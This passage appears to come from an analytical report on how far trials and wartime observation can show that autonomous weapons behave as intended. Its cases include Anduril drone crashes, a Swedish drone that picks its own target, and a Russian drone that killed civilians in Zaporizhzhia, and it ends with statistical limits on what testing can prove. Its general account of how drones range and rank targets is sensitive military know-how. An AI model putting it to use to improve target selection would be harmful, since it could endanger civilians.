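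Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and said in its blog post that it runs thousands of tests a year. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote, describing failure as an essential part of development. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said established companies were trying to "knock us down a peg". Rivals may well have passed stories to reporters, but that would not change whether the drones crashed.

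The argument about development is a good one for prototypes. A company that pushes its machines to their limits should expect to break some, and one that reports no failures is probably testing too gently. Anduril cites an Altius trial in which checks found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed it, and the drone flew two days later. The argument is weaker for a product already in service. Anduril described the Altius as battle-ready and had sent hundreds to Ukraine before the two crashes at Eglin. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase worth up to $50 million.

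Outsiders cannot tell whether the crashes were "isolated". Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 1 per cent in 200 similar launches, but 20 per cent in ten. Anduril's thousands of tests are of little help in estimating the rate, because they also cover boats, jets and command software.

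### Flights that worked

The most prominent success is the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used after its simulated dogfights. DARPA announced in April 2024 that learned agents had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the last of them against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which aircraft won.

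Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight. This pace let the team correct problems within days, but it also meant that the flights tested a series of different programs. If the last version contained a new error, the earlier flights could not have revealed it. The same applies to the 2,000 hours that Anduril quotes for the Altius, because the company updates its software continually and each change makes the earlier hours weaker evidence about the current version.

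*Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Saab's agent controlled a Gripen E fighter in long-range combat scenarios. The trials tested flying and tactics, so they don't show how well the software would tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 came closer to a trial of an autonomous weapon. A small BAE Systems drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. Nobody intervened in the choice. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which relays a TechRadar report from that September, says people had defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout.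 The headline of TechRadar's report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans.

The software came from a company called Scaleout. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how such a system works, based on a winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden. It names a different drone, so it may describe another flight. The drone first detects and classifies vehicles in its camera images. It then estimates how far away each one is, using the known size of that type of vehicle. In the standard camera model, the distance is

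$$Z=\frac{fH}{h},$$

where $H$ is the vehicle's real height, $h$ its height in the image in pixels, and $f$ the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With $f$ at 1,000, a vehicle 3 metres high that fills 10 pixels is 300 metres away. If the software mistakes it for a type that is 4 metres high, it will place the vehicle at 400 metres. An error in recognition therefore also becomes an error in location. Scaleout reports that averaging many images brought its position estimates to within 1 or 2 metres of the target.

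Next, a weighted formula ranks the vehicles, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. In an invented example, the formula multiplies a vehicle's military value by the software's confidence. A radar vehicle worth 10 points, detected with a confidence of 0.5, scores 5. An engineering vehicle worth 6 points, detected with a confidence of 0.9, scores 5.4, so the drone attacks the less valuable target. People can set the criteria before the flight but may not foresee which vehicle the drone will choose. The ranking also changes during the flight as the drone detects more vehicles.

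If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Scaleout says that pursuit stayed stable through such interruptions and that heavy fog "challenged" its detection models, but it gives no hit rate.

The Swedish strike is good evidence that a small drone can find, rank and hit a vehicle without a person choosing it, but much weaker evidence that the drone would avoid hitting the wrong vehicle. Neither InternetUA nor Scaleout mentions civilian vehicles among the objects on the range, and the people who drew the map controlled what was inside it. A map can keep a drone out of a village, but it would not have protected the milk tanker in the earlier example, which was on the right stretch of road. The strike was also part of a three-day company event for about 20 start-ups and technology firms, and the organisers had good reason to choose conditions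 in which their products would work.

Many other trials keep the choice of target with a person. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a US Army trial at Fort Bragg in August 2026 in which a turret for shooting down drones needed human authorisation to fire. In Florida in January 2026, one operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets. The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm* reports that the operator assigned the objectives, while software from Auterion, a drone company, handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. Such trials can show that a weapon reliably reaches its target, but they do not test whether it would have chosen the right target itself.

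### Which part failed

Two of the American failures were mechanical. A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in early 2025, and Anduril blamed a rotor problem. That August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned test flight. A crewed aircraft could have suffered either fault, so neither is evidence about autonomy.

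The boats that idled in May probably had an integration fault, meaning a fault in how separately built parts work together. Anduril's remark about systems built on different assumptions suggests this, though "a software fault" could also describe an ordinary programming error in Lattice. The June accident began with human error. Jamming in Ukraine is a separate category because the aircraft met conditions their designers had underestimated.

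Wrong decisions by the autonomous control software are the failures that matter most for predicting how an autonomous weapon will behave. The best candidate is the June boat's unexplained turn towards the towboat. The July collision may be another, if the moving boat was steering itself. Reuters reported how the Altius drones fell at Eglin but not why, so neither crash can be classified. A broken wing, a bad sensor or a mistaken command from the flight software could each make a drone spiral into the ground.

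The June accident is the only one for which a detailed account of a safety investigation is public, and that account appeared in a journalist's book. Reports of the others rely on a leaked video, unnamed sources or a company's description of its own product. Such sources are also more likely to reveal dramatic failures, such as one boat ramming another, than a drone ignoring a valid target. Failures of the less visible kind may therefore be more common than press reports suggest.

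Published successes have a similar weakness. Altius-600M drones achieved a 100 per cent hit rate against targets at sea in live-fire tests in Taiwan, according to the OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026). That rate is much more impressive if the army fired 50 drones than if it fired three. How much the result shows also depends on whether anyone was jamming the drones, since jamming had defeated the Altius in Ukraine.

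Armed forces presumably know more about their weapons' performance than they publish, but it is hard to tell how they use that knowledge. DroneXL, citing the Financial Times, reports that Germany planned to divide contracts worth up to €900 million for attack drones among three companies, although one company's systems had failed badly in recent military trials. The defence ministry may have had good reasons, such as a fault that was easy to correct or better results elsewhere. Without knowing the number of launches and hits and the cause of each miss, outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry reasonably expected the weapon to keep improving or ignored the trials.

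## Observation of weapons used in war

Weapons used in war operate in real cities, under heavy jamming and against an enemy who wants them to fail, conditions that trials reproduce only in part. But wars are not designed to produce evidence, so outsiders have to work out what an autonomous weapon did from wreckage, videos and the accounts of people who often have a stake in the answer.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

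On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded close to people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation in August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Many other outlets retold the story, but they mostly relied on the same investigation, so their reports add little independent evidence.

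The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing aircraft. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), the standard model is made of plywood and other simple parts, has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres and needs an operator with a radio link. The AI version has only a camera and an onboard computer.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how investigators believe the drone works. An operator programs it to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and its computer uses stored images of the terrain to keep it on course. When the drone gets close, a recognition model detects the kinds of object it was trained to find, such as propane tanks, and the drone attacks one of them. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister,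 similarly says that an operator can tell such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon because its software selects the object to attack.

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules but no radio antennas in the debris of this attack and other Molniya strikes on the city. The modules are small computers for robotics and computer vision that cost a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia recognised its product in the newspaper's photographs. The data on the modules was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code that specified which objects to attack.

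The investigators concluded that nobody was steering the drone, partly because it had no antenna and flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. A drone on a fibre-optic cable would also send no radio signals, but it would leave cable behind. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna alone is not conclusive, because an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link, but that such a drone would not need a Jetson.

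The computer alone is weak evidence that the drone recognises targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could use it to navigate by terrain when jamming blocks satellite navigation. DroneXL itself describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as using the same computer this way. The most important evidence is therefore the code for recognising propane tanks, which a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates would not need. Investigators have described this code but not published it.

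Meduza also notes that the two wrecks officials showed to reporters came from drones that had failed to explode. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, so the claim that this drone carried the same equipment relies on statements by Ukrainian officials. The claim is plausible, given the silent group and the similar wrecks from other attacks on the city.

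### Place, object and flight path

Ukrainian officials say Russia hit more than 200 petrol stations in June and July, and CNN confirmed at least 30 videos of such attacks (Walsh, Wright and colleagues, *Russia's new target*, 2026). An elite Russian drone unit posted video of nine. In May, the mayor of Kharkiv said that 15 strikes had hit 11 of the city's petrol stations in a week, and that Russia had programmed V2U drones to look for them (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says*, 2026). In a campaign of this size, attacking petrol stations was a human policy, so the choice of target is not part of the gap between intended and actual behaviour.

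The drone also seems to have chosen the kind of object its designers intended. A model trained to find propane tanks would be expected to head for one at a petrol station, and nothing published suggests that it mistook something else for a tank. But the drone never arrived, so investigators can only say that its target was "most likely" the tanks. The strike is therefore not evidence of how well or badly the software recognised objects.

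The drone's clearest departure from the plan was its flight path, which took it into an apartment building instead of around it. If its camera could see a tank, the drone should have missed the building by flying straight towards the tank. So it had probably not found a tank yet, had lost sight of one, or had swung too wide while turning towards one. A gust of wind or a damaged control surface could also have caused the collision.

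Only the Russian developers have the facts needed to tell which source of the gap this was. An engineer at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the Times that the developers had trained the weapon in simulation. If the simulated stations stood in open ground, the city setting was an example of distribution shift. If the developers never required the drone to avoid buildings, the requirements did not match the purpose, and if they did, the system failed to meet the requirements. A simple autopilot or a human pilot can also fly into a wall, so the software's freedom to choose a target may not have contributed to the deaths. A pilot with a video link might have noticed the building or the people, but might not have spared them if ordered to attack a petrol station.

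It is also unclear whether this engagement was unintended. The developers seem to have been aiming at tanks rather than people, but anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city should expect to kill civilians. Who is legally responsible is a separate question from whether the weapon did what its developers intended.

Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes on the city's petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured. If her count includes the two men who died later of their wounds, the drone that hit the wall caused three of the four deaths. That drone would count as a miss, which shows why a hit rate is a poor measure of harm, although one event can't show that misses are generally more dangerous than hits.

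If the six drones ran the same software and several flew into buildings, that would support Scharre's argument that one fault can repeat across every copy of a weapon. If only one flew into a building, a gust or a broken part would be a better explanation. Published accounts report that some of the AI drones exploded and others did not, but they don't include where each came down.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that Russia was looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them. Local officials said the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. If they are right, Russia is testing and evaluating the system in an inhabited city. It must also be learning slowly, because a drone without a transmitter cannot send back images. The developers would have to rely on footage from other drones and on whatever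 Ukrainians publish.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. An earlier CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The two statements are compatible because "casualties" can include the injured.

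One of the earlier reports would be more worrying than the Zaporizhzhia case if confirmed. In September 2025 the Ukrainian news site Mezha quoted Beskrestnov as saying that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market. Either someone had set the drone to attack people, or its software had mistaken the crowd for something else. The second would be a recognition failure, which the Zaporizhzhia case was not. Nobody can tell which happened without the drone's code or flight record.

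### Bakhmut and Libya

Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers about two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a single test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to InternetUA's summary of his account, quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyi's description of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and puts the number of drones at ten.

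The inspection is weak support for that boast. Bodies on a battlefield do not show which weapon killed them, or when, unless someone looked at the same ground just before the attack. Two deaths would also leave most of the ten drones unaccounted for. The others might have hit vehicles, missed, failed to explode or attacked bushes. It would help to know how many people were in the area, because killing two out of two is a very different result from killing two out of 20. InternetUA notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots.

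Kokhanovskyi also sells drones, so ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as a weapon maker's claim. He had little obvious reason, though, to invent a test that most armed forces would find embarrassing, and two deaths is a modest result to claim. The test probably happened, but nobody outside the company can say how well it went.

If the account is accurate, the drones did almost exactly what people intended, because the intention was so broad. A drone ordered to attack anything in an area can depart from that order only by hitting nothing or by leaving the area. A drone that killed a medic, a surrendering soldier or a farmer who had stayed behind would still have followed the order. A small gap between intended and actual behaviour is therefore a sign of a safe weapon only if the intention was reasonably precise. Kokhanovskyi's customers may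 see this too. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same report said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

The test also does not seem to have led to wider use at the time. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, and concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War similarly judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that AI-equipped drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

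An older claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020 armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. Many news reports turned this into a claim that an autonomous weapon had killed for the first time.

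The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or any attack in which the drone had chosen its own target. Its wording allows for the possibility that ordinary armed drones did all the killing. A drone programmed to be able to attack without a data link may also not have used that ability on a given day, and the maker, STM, said in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Part of the panel's job was to monitor an arms embargo, and for that purpose the weapon's presence in Libya mattered much more than the mode it flew in. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous weapon killed someone, and no evidence about whether one behaved as intended.

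### Steering to a target that a person chose

The most encouraging wartime evidence comes from terminal guidance. The intention is clear here because the operator has picked a particular vehicle or trench, and the difficulty is getting the drone to it.

CSIS reports that portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so the operator of a drone without guidance loses control just before the hit. Hills and buildings also block the radio signal as the drone descends. The signal can arrive two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck moving at 80 kilometres per hour travels 44 to 67 metres. Only a few pilots are skilled enough to anticipate some of these problems.

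With terminal guidance, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it from outside the jammer's range. In the system made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target's movement while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100. It does not have to work out what a tank is for or whether a particular one is worth attacking, because a person has already chosen the target.

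CSIS reports that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Front-line operators separately told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10–15 per cent of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 per cent.

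| How the drone reaches its target | Success rate reported to CSIS |
|---|---|
| Most small drones flown by hand | 10–15% |
| Small drones flown by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

CSIS summarises the benefit as three to four times as many successful strikes, which fits only the top of its range for manual flight. An increase from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold, while a pilot who already succeeds half the time would succeed about 1.5 times as often. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making average pilots at least as good as the best ones.

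Another of CSIS's figures allows a rough check. If each drone has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the average number of drones needed for one success is

$$\frac{1}{p}.$$

At a success rate of 12 per cent, each target takes about eight drones on average, and at 75 per cent it takes 1.3. CSIS reports that units using the guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent with the success rates, but they are not independent evidence because the same circle of people supplied both.

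These numbers are estimates from interviews, without published counts of launches and hits. Some of the companies that CSIS interviewed sell guidance systems, which gives them a reason to favour high figures. The success rate also depends on where the count starts. If enemy fire and jamming stopped half of all drones before they could lock on, a success rate of 75 per cent after lock-on would be 37.5 per cent per launch. Units might also save their guided drones for large targets such as tanks, which are easier to hit. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year, so the early users may not have been typical.

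The definition of success is also fairly generous. CSIS explains that operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. The figures describe the war in early 2025, and both armies have changed their drones and jammers since then.

Even after a large allowance for all this, the improvement is probably real. Jamming, radio shadows and delay are well-understood problems, and software that doesn't need the radio link removes all of them from the last stretch of flight. A drone that loses its signal and falls into a garden has also failed to do what its operator intended, and terminal guidance makes that less common. This is good evidence that autonomy can narrow the gap between intended and actual behaviour as well as widen it.

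But the figures don't show where the other 20 to 30 per cent of guided drones went. Some presumably hit the ground, and others may have followed the wrong vehicle. Guidance can also remove the pilot's last chance to call off an attack. If a bus pulls up beside the target after lock-on, the pilot might be able to steer the drone away, but not if the signal is jammed.

A drone that can steer itself to a target cannot necessarily choose one. The Zaporizhzhia drone had to find a target that no person had pointed out, which is much harder. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described what the armies had as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found in August 2026 that drone autonomy in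 the American forces still required significant involvement from pilots.

### Which evidence survives

A drone that works as intended usually destroys itself, so investigators learn most from those that fail to explode. In a hypothetical attack by 100 drones, ten fail to detonate. If investigators recover a readable computer from eight of those ten, but from only 5 per cent of the 90 that exploded, almost two-thirds of the computers they study will come from the tenth of the drones that didn't explode. The recovered drones are therefore not a fair sample, though they don't necessarily make the software look worse than it is, because a drone with a faulty fuze may still have found its target.

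The press also favours dramatic failures, as it did with the American trials. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had crashed into an empty warehouse, probably nobody would have written about it. Near the front, where few civilians or reporters remain, a mistaken strike on a soldier or an abandoned car may go unrecorded.

Armies normally confirm a hit from the video a piloted drone sends back. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies jammed and without pilot input, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. This is too strong, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the stored images and code, and a surviving computer could in principle hold a log of the whole flight. Reading this data depends on the maker leaving it unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, according to CSIS. This also makes it harder for anyone on the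 Russian side to find out what a Ukrainian drone was looking for. The public is therefore likely to know more about Russian target-selecting drones than Ukrainian ones.

Video of a weapon's flight path is only indirect evidence of whether a person or software was steering it. The Russian company ZALA Aero says its Lancet, a loitering munition, has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones with the help of AI. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the final manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot. They may be right, but good guidance software might eventually fly much as a person does.

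Armies and their suppliers also have reasons to describe weapons in ways that suit them. Makers gain from claims of advanced autonomy. An army may exaggerate what its weapons can do to frighten the enemy, or conceal it so that the enemy does not prepare. After a strike on civilians, the attacker may find it more convenient to blame a malfunction than to admit that it decided to strike, while the other side gains from describing the weapon as out of control. Ukraine wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia, so it has an interest in showing what those chips do. Its findings about Zaporizhzhia may still be correct, but this interest is a reason to want the code published. Similar disputes arise over software that only advises people, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

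Russian claims need the same caution. Litnarovych's *Russia claims Ukraine is using AI drones that lock onto faces* describes a pro-war Russian channel's allegation that Ukrainian drones steer themselves towards people by their facial outlines and body heat. Nobody had independently verified the allegation. Ukraine does test drones that select their own targets, and its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that its forces were doing so in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza noted in August that no deaths had been reported from these drones' attacks. The drones may have killed no one, or Russian investigators may have been unable to tell them from the many Ukrainian drones that people still steer.

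## What a finite number of tests can show

Reports from wars almost never include the number of times a weapon behaved as intended. Testers can supply that number because they decide how many trials to run and record every result. But a weapon that passes every trial could still have a surprisingly high failure rate.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose a drone has the same probability $p$ of striking the wrong thing in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it completes $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A drone that fails one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row, so ten clean tests can't rule out a rate that bad. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate if a weapon that bad would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

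$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

It takes 2,995 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 4,740.

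*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a drone with a higher failure rate than claimed would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that the drone is as good as claimed, which also depends on what people knew about the drone before the tests.

The standard also makes it hard for sufficiently reliable weapons to pass. A drone that fails once in 2,000 uses has half the permitted failure rate, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 uses.

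### What a weapon programme can afford

Guided missiles are test-fired far less often. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US Navy attempted three test shots of the AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks enemy radars, and one succeeded. *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), gives a total of four attempts so far. Even four successes out of four would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent. The Navy planned to declare the missile ready for initial use in late 2026, before formal operational tests begin.

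The StormBreaker glide bomb has had more tests, but not thousands. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* reports eight releases from the F-35B in fiscal 2022, split between two versions of the aircraft's software. DOT&E reports four test missions on two types of aircraft the following year. There were two successful operational tests in 2024, and DOT&E lists the availability of test ranges as one of the causes of delay.

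A larger series of tests can still leave a wide range of possible failure rates. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official* reports that the JASSM cruise missile succeeded in 15 of 16 test shots, which its maker said verified it as a reliable weapon. The observed failure rate is 6 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the same level of confidence. That record may be good enough to justify buying more missiles, since a commander can fire two at one target. It would be far too weak to show that a weapon rarely strikes the wrong thing, and shots at a prepared target don't test that anyway.

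Cheap drones make large numbers of tests more affordable. The Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 each for its first 30,000 attack drones and $2,300 each in later rounds, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). At the higher price, 2,995 drones cost about $15 million, a small part of a $1 billion programme. The price of the drones is therefore no longer the main obstacle to testing, though range time, targets and staff to check what each drone struck would add to the cost.

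The number of drones in use also makes a stricter standard desirable. In testimony to the US Senate about the same programme, West (2026) said the Pentagon intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. If each flew one mission with a failure rate of one in 1,000, about 200 would fail.

### Rare targets

Test results can also mislead when harmless objects make up a much larger share of what a weapon encounters in the field than they did on the range. Suppose one object in 1,000 along a drone's route is a target, and the recognition software finds 95 per cent of the targets but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among a million objects, the software flags 950 of the 1,000 targets and 9,990 of the 999,000 other objects. Only about 9 per cent of the 10,940 flagged objects are targets.

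If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $s$ the share of targets found and $f$ the share of other objects wrongly flagged, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

On a test range with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles, the same software would have the same error rates, but 99 per cent of the vehicles it flagged would be targets. The Patriot figures from 2003 had the same cause, since real missiles were very rare among thousands of friendly flights.

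The example counts flags rather than strikes. A drone that attacked the first object it flagged would be wrong about 10 times in 11, but one that compared many objects and attacked the highest-scoring one might do much better. A person who reviewed every flag could also reject most of the false flags, if the images were clear enough.

For nine in ten flags on this route to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 9,500. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to run it on about 28,000 harmless objects without a mistake. This is feasible with photographs, which cost much less than missiles, but the objects have to be different from one another. If testers use 28,000 video frames of the same 50 trucks, and the software tends to repeat its answer from frame to frame, they have run closer to 50 independent tests.

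### More combinations than tests

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". A rough count supports this. Five conditions (weather, terrain, target type, jamming and clutter) with only four settings each, such as clear, rain, fog and snow for the weather, produce $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations. Five more conditions with two settings each, such as day or night, would raise the number to 32,768.

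One flight in each of the 1,024 combinations might be affordable with cheap drones, but a single flight without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent in that combination. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 in each combination separately would take more than three million flights.

Engineers therefore choose tests that cover the combinations of only a few conditions at a time. With three conditions that are either present or absent, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

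| Test | Fog | Jamming | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

The savings grow quickly. In the larger example, the five conditions have 160 possible pairs of settings, and each flight includes ten of them. Sixteen well-chosen flights cover all the pairs, and 64 cover all 640 triples. Analysts can also reuse every flight, comparing the foggy flights with the rest to estimate the effect of fog, then regrouping the same flights to estimate the effect of jamming. DOT&E (2015) describes using designed experiments of this kind to test efficiently across the operating envelope, and adds that working out the envelope sometimes reveals important conditions that the written requirements left out.

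The four tests in the table never combine fog, jamming and clutter, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present. The 16 flights include only a quarter of the possible combinations of three settings, and the 64 flights include only a quarter of the possible combinations of four. Real accidents can depend on three conditions at once. The loss of the Tornado involved a missile-like descent, a failed identification signal and an isolated battery, and tests that covered only pairs of these conditions might not have revealed the problem.

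A flight can also include the combination that triggers a fault and still not reveal it. If fog and jamming together cause a failure one time in ten, the single flight that combines them will probably succeed. The tested settings may be too far apart, as in the experiment where most of the loss from fog occurred between clear air and moderate fog. No test design covers a condition that nobody listed, such as crossing the International Date Line, which disabled the F-22s' computers.

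These gaps are harder to fill for software than for a physical structure such as a bridge. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with ten tonnes can be confident that it will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software has no such continuity. It fails because of "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than too much of some measurable stress, so passing a difficult test does not guarantee passing an apparently easier one.

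### Where the bound stops applying

The $3/n$ bound applies only to conditions that the tests represent fairly. Suppose a drone completes 2,995 daylight flights without a failure, and an army then flies a tenth of its missions at dusk, when the drone fails one time in five. The overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent, 20 times the 0.1 per cent maximum calculated from the daylight tests. The experiments with darkened images showed that large drops in recognition at dusk are realistic.

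Missile defence has the same difficulty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* argues that an interceptor's chance of hitting its target varies with the geometry of the intercept, the time of day, debris and countermeasures, so no single probability applies.

An enemy has a strong reason to change that mixture. Suppose a certain pattern of netting always makes a drone attack the wrong vehicle, and drones meet it by chance once in 10,000 flights. A series of 2,995 tests would not include it about three times in four. Even if the testers had measured the failure rate perfectly, at 0.01 per cent, an enemy who discovered the pattern could put it on every truck and raise the rate to 100 per cent. Against an enemy, the failure rate in the worst condition they can create matters more than the average rate.

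Software updates also weaken the record, as they did for the X-62A, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, self-driving cars have covered 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that they are as safe as human drivers. If the assessors are certain that a new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are 80 per cent sure, about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version also had strong evidence about its design, and the calculation does not assume that this evidence carries over directly to the new one.

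This is a serious problem for cheap drones. West told the Senate that manufacturers would improve their products "in weekly or monthly cycles". A manufacturer that released a new version every week and wanted to test each one 2,995 times would have to fly about 430 tests a day. In practice, testers would have to argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies after most updates, which is easier to argue for a change to the battery display than for a retrained recognition model.

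Finally, flights by many copies of one drone may not be independent. In the earlier example, one condition made 1,000 identical drones fail together on one day in 1,000. If testers fly all 1,000 on each of three days without a failure, they have 3,000 clean flights but have sampled only three days. Three clean days are compatible with a condition that arises on up to 63 per cent of days, whereas 3,000 clean independent flights would be enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. To learn about a shared fault, testers have to vary the days, places and opponents, because flying more copies in the same conditions adds almost no information.

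### When the required rate is very low

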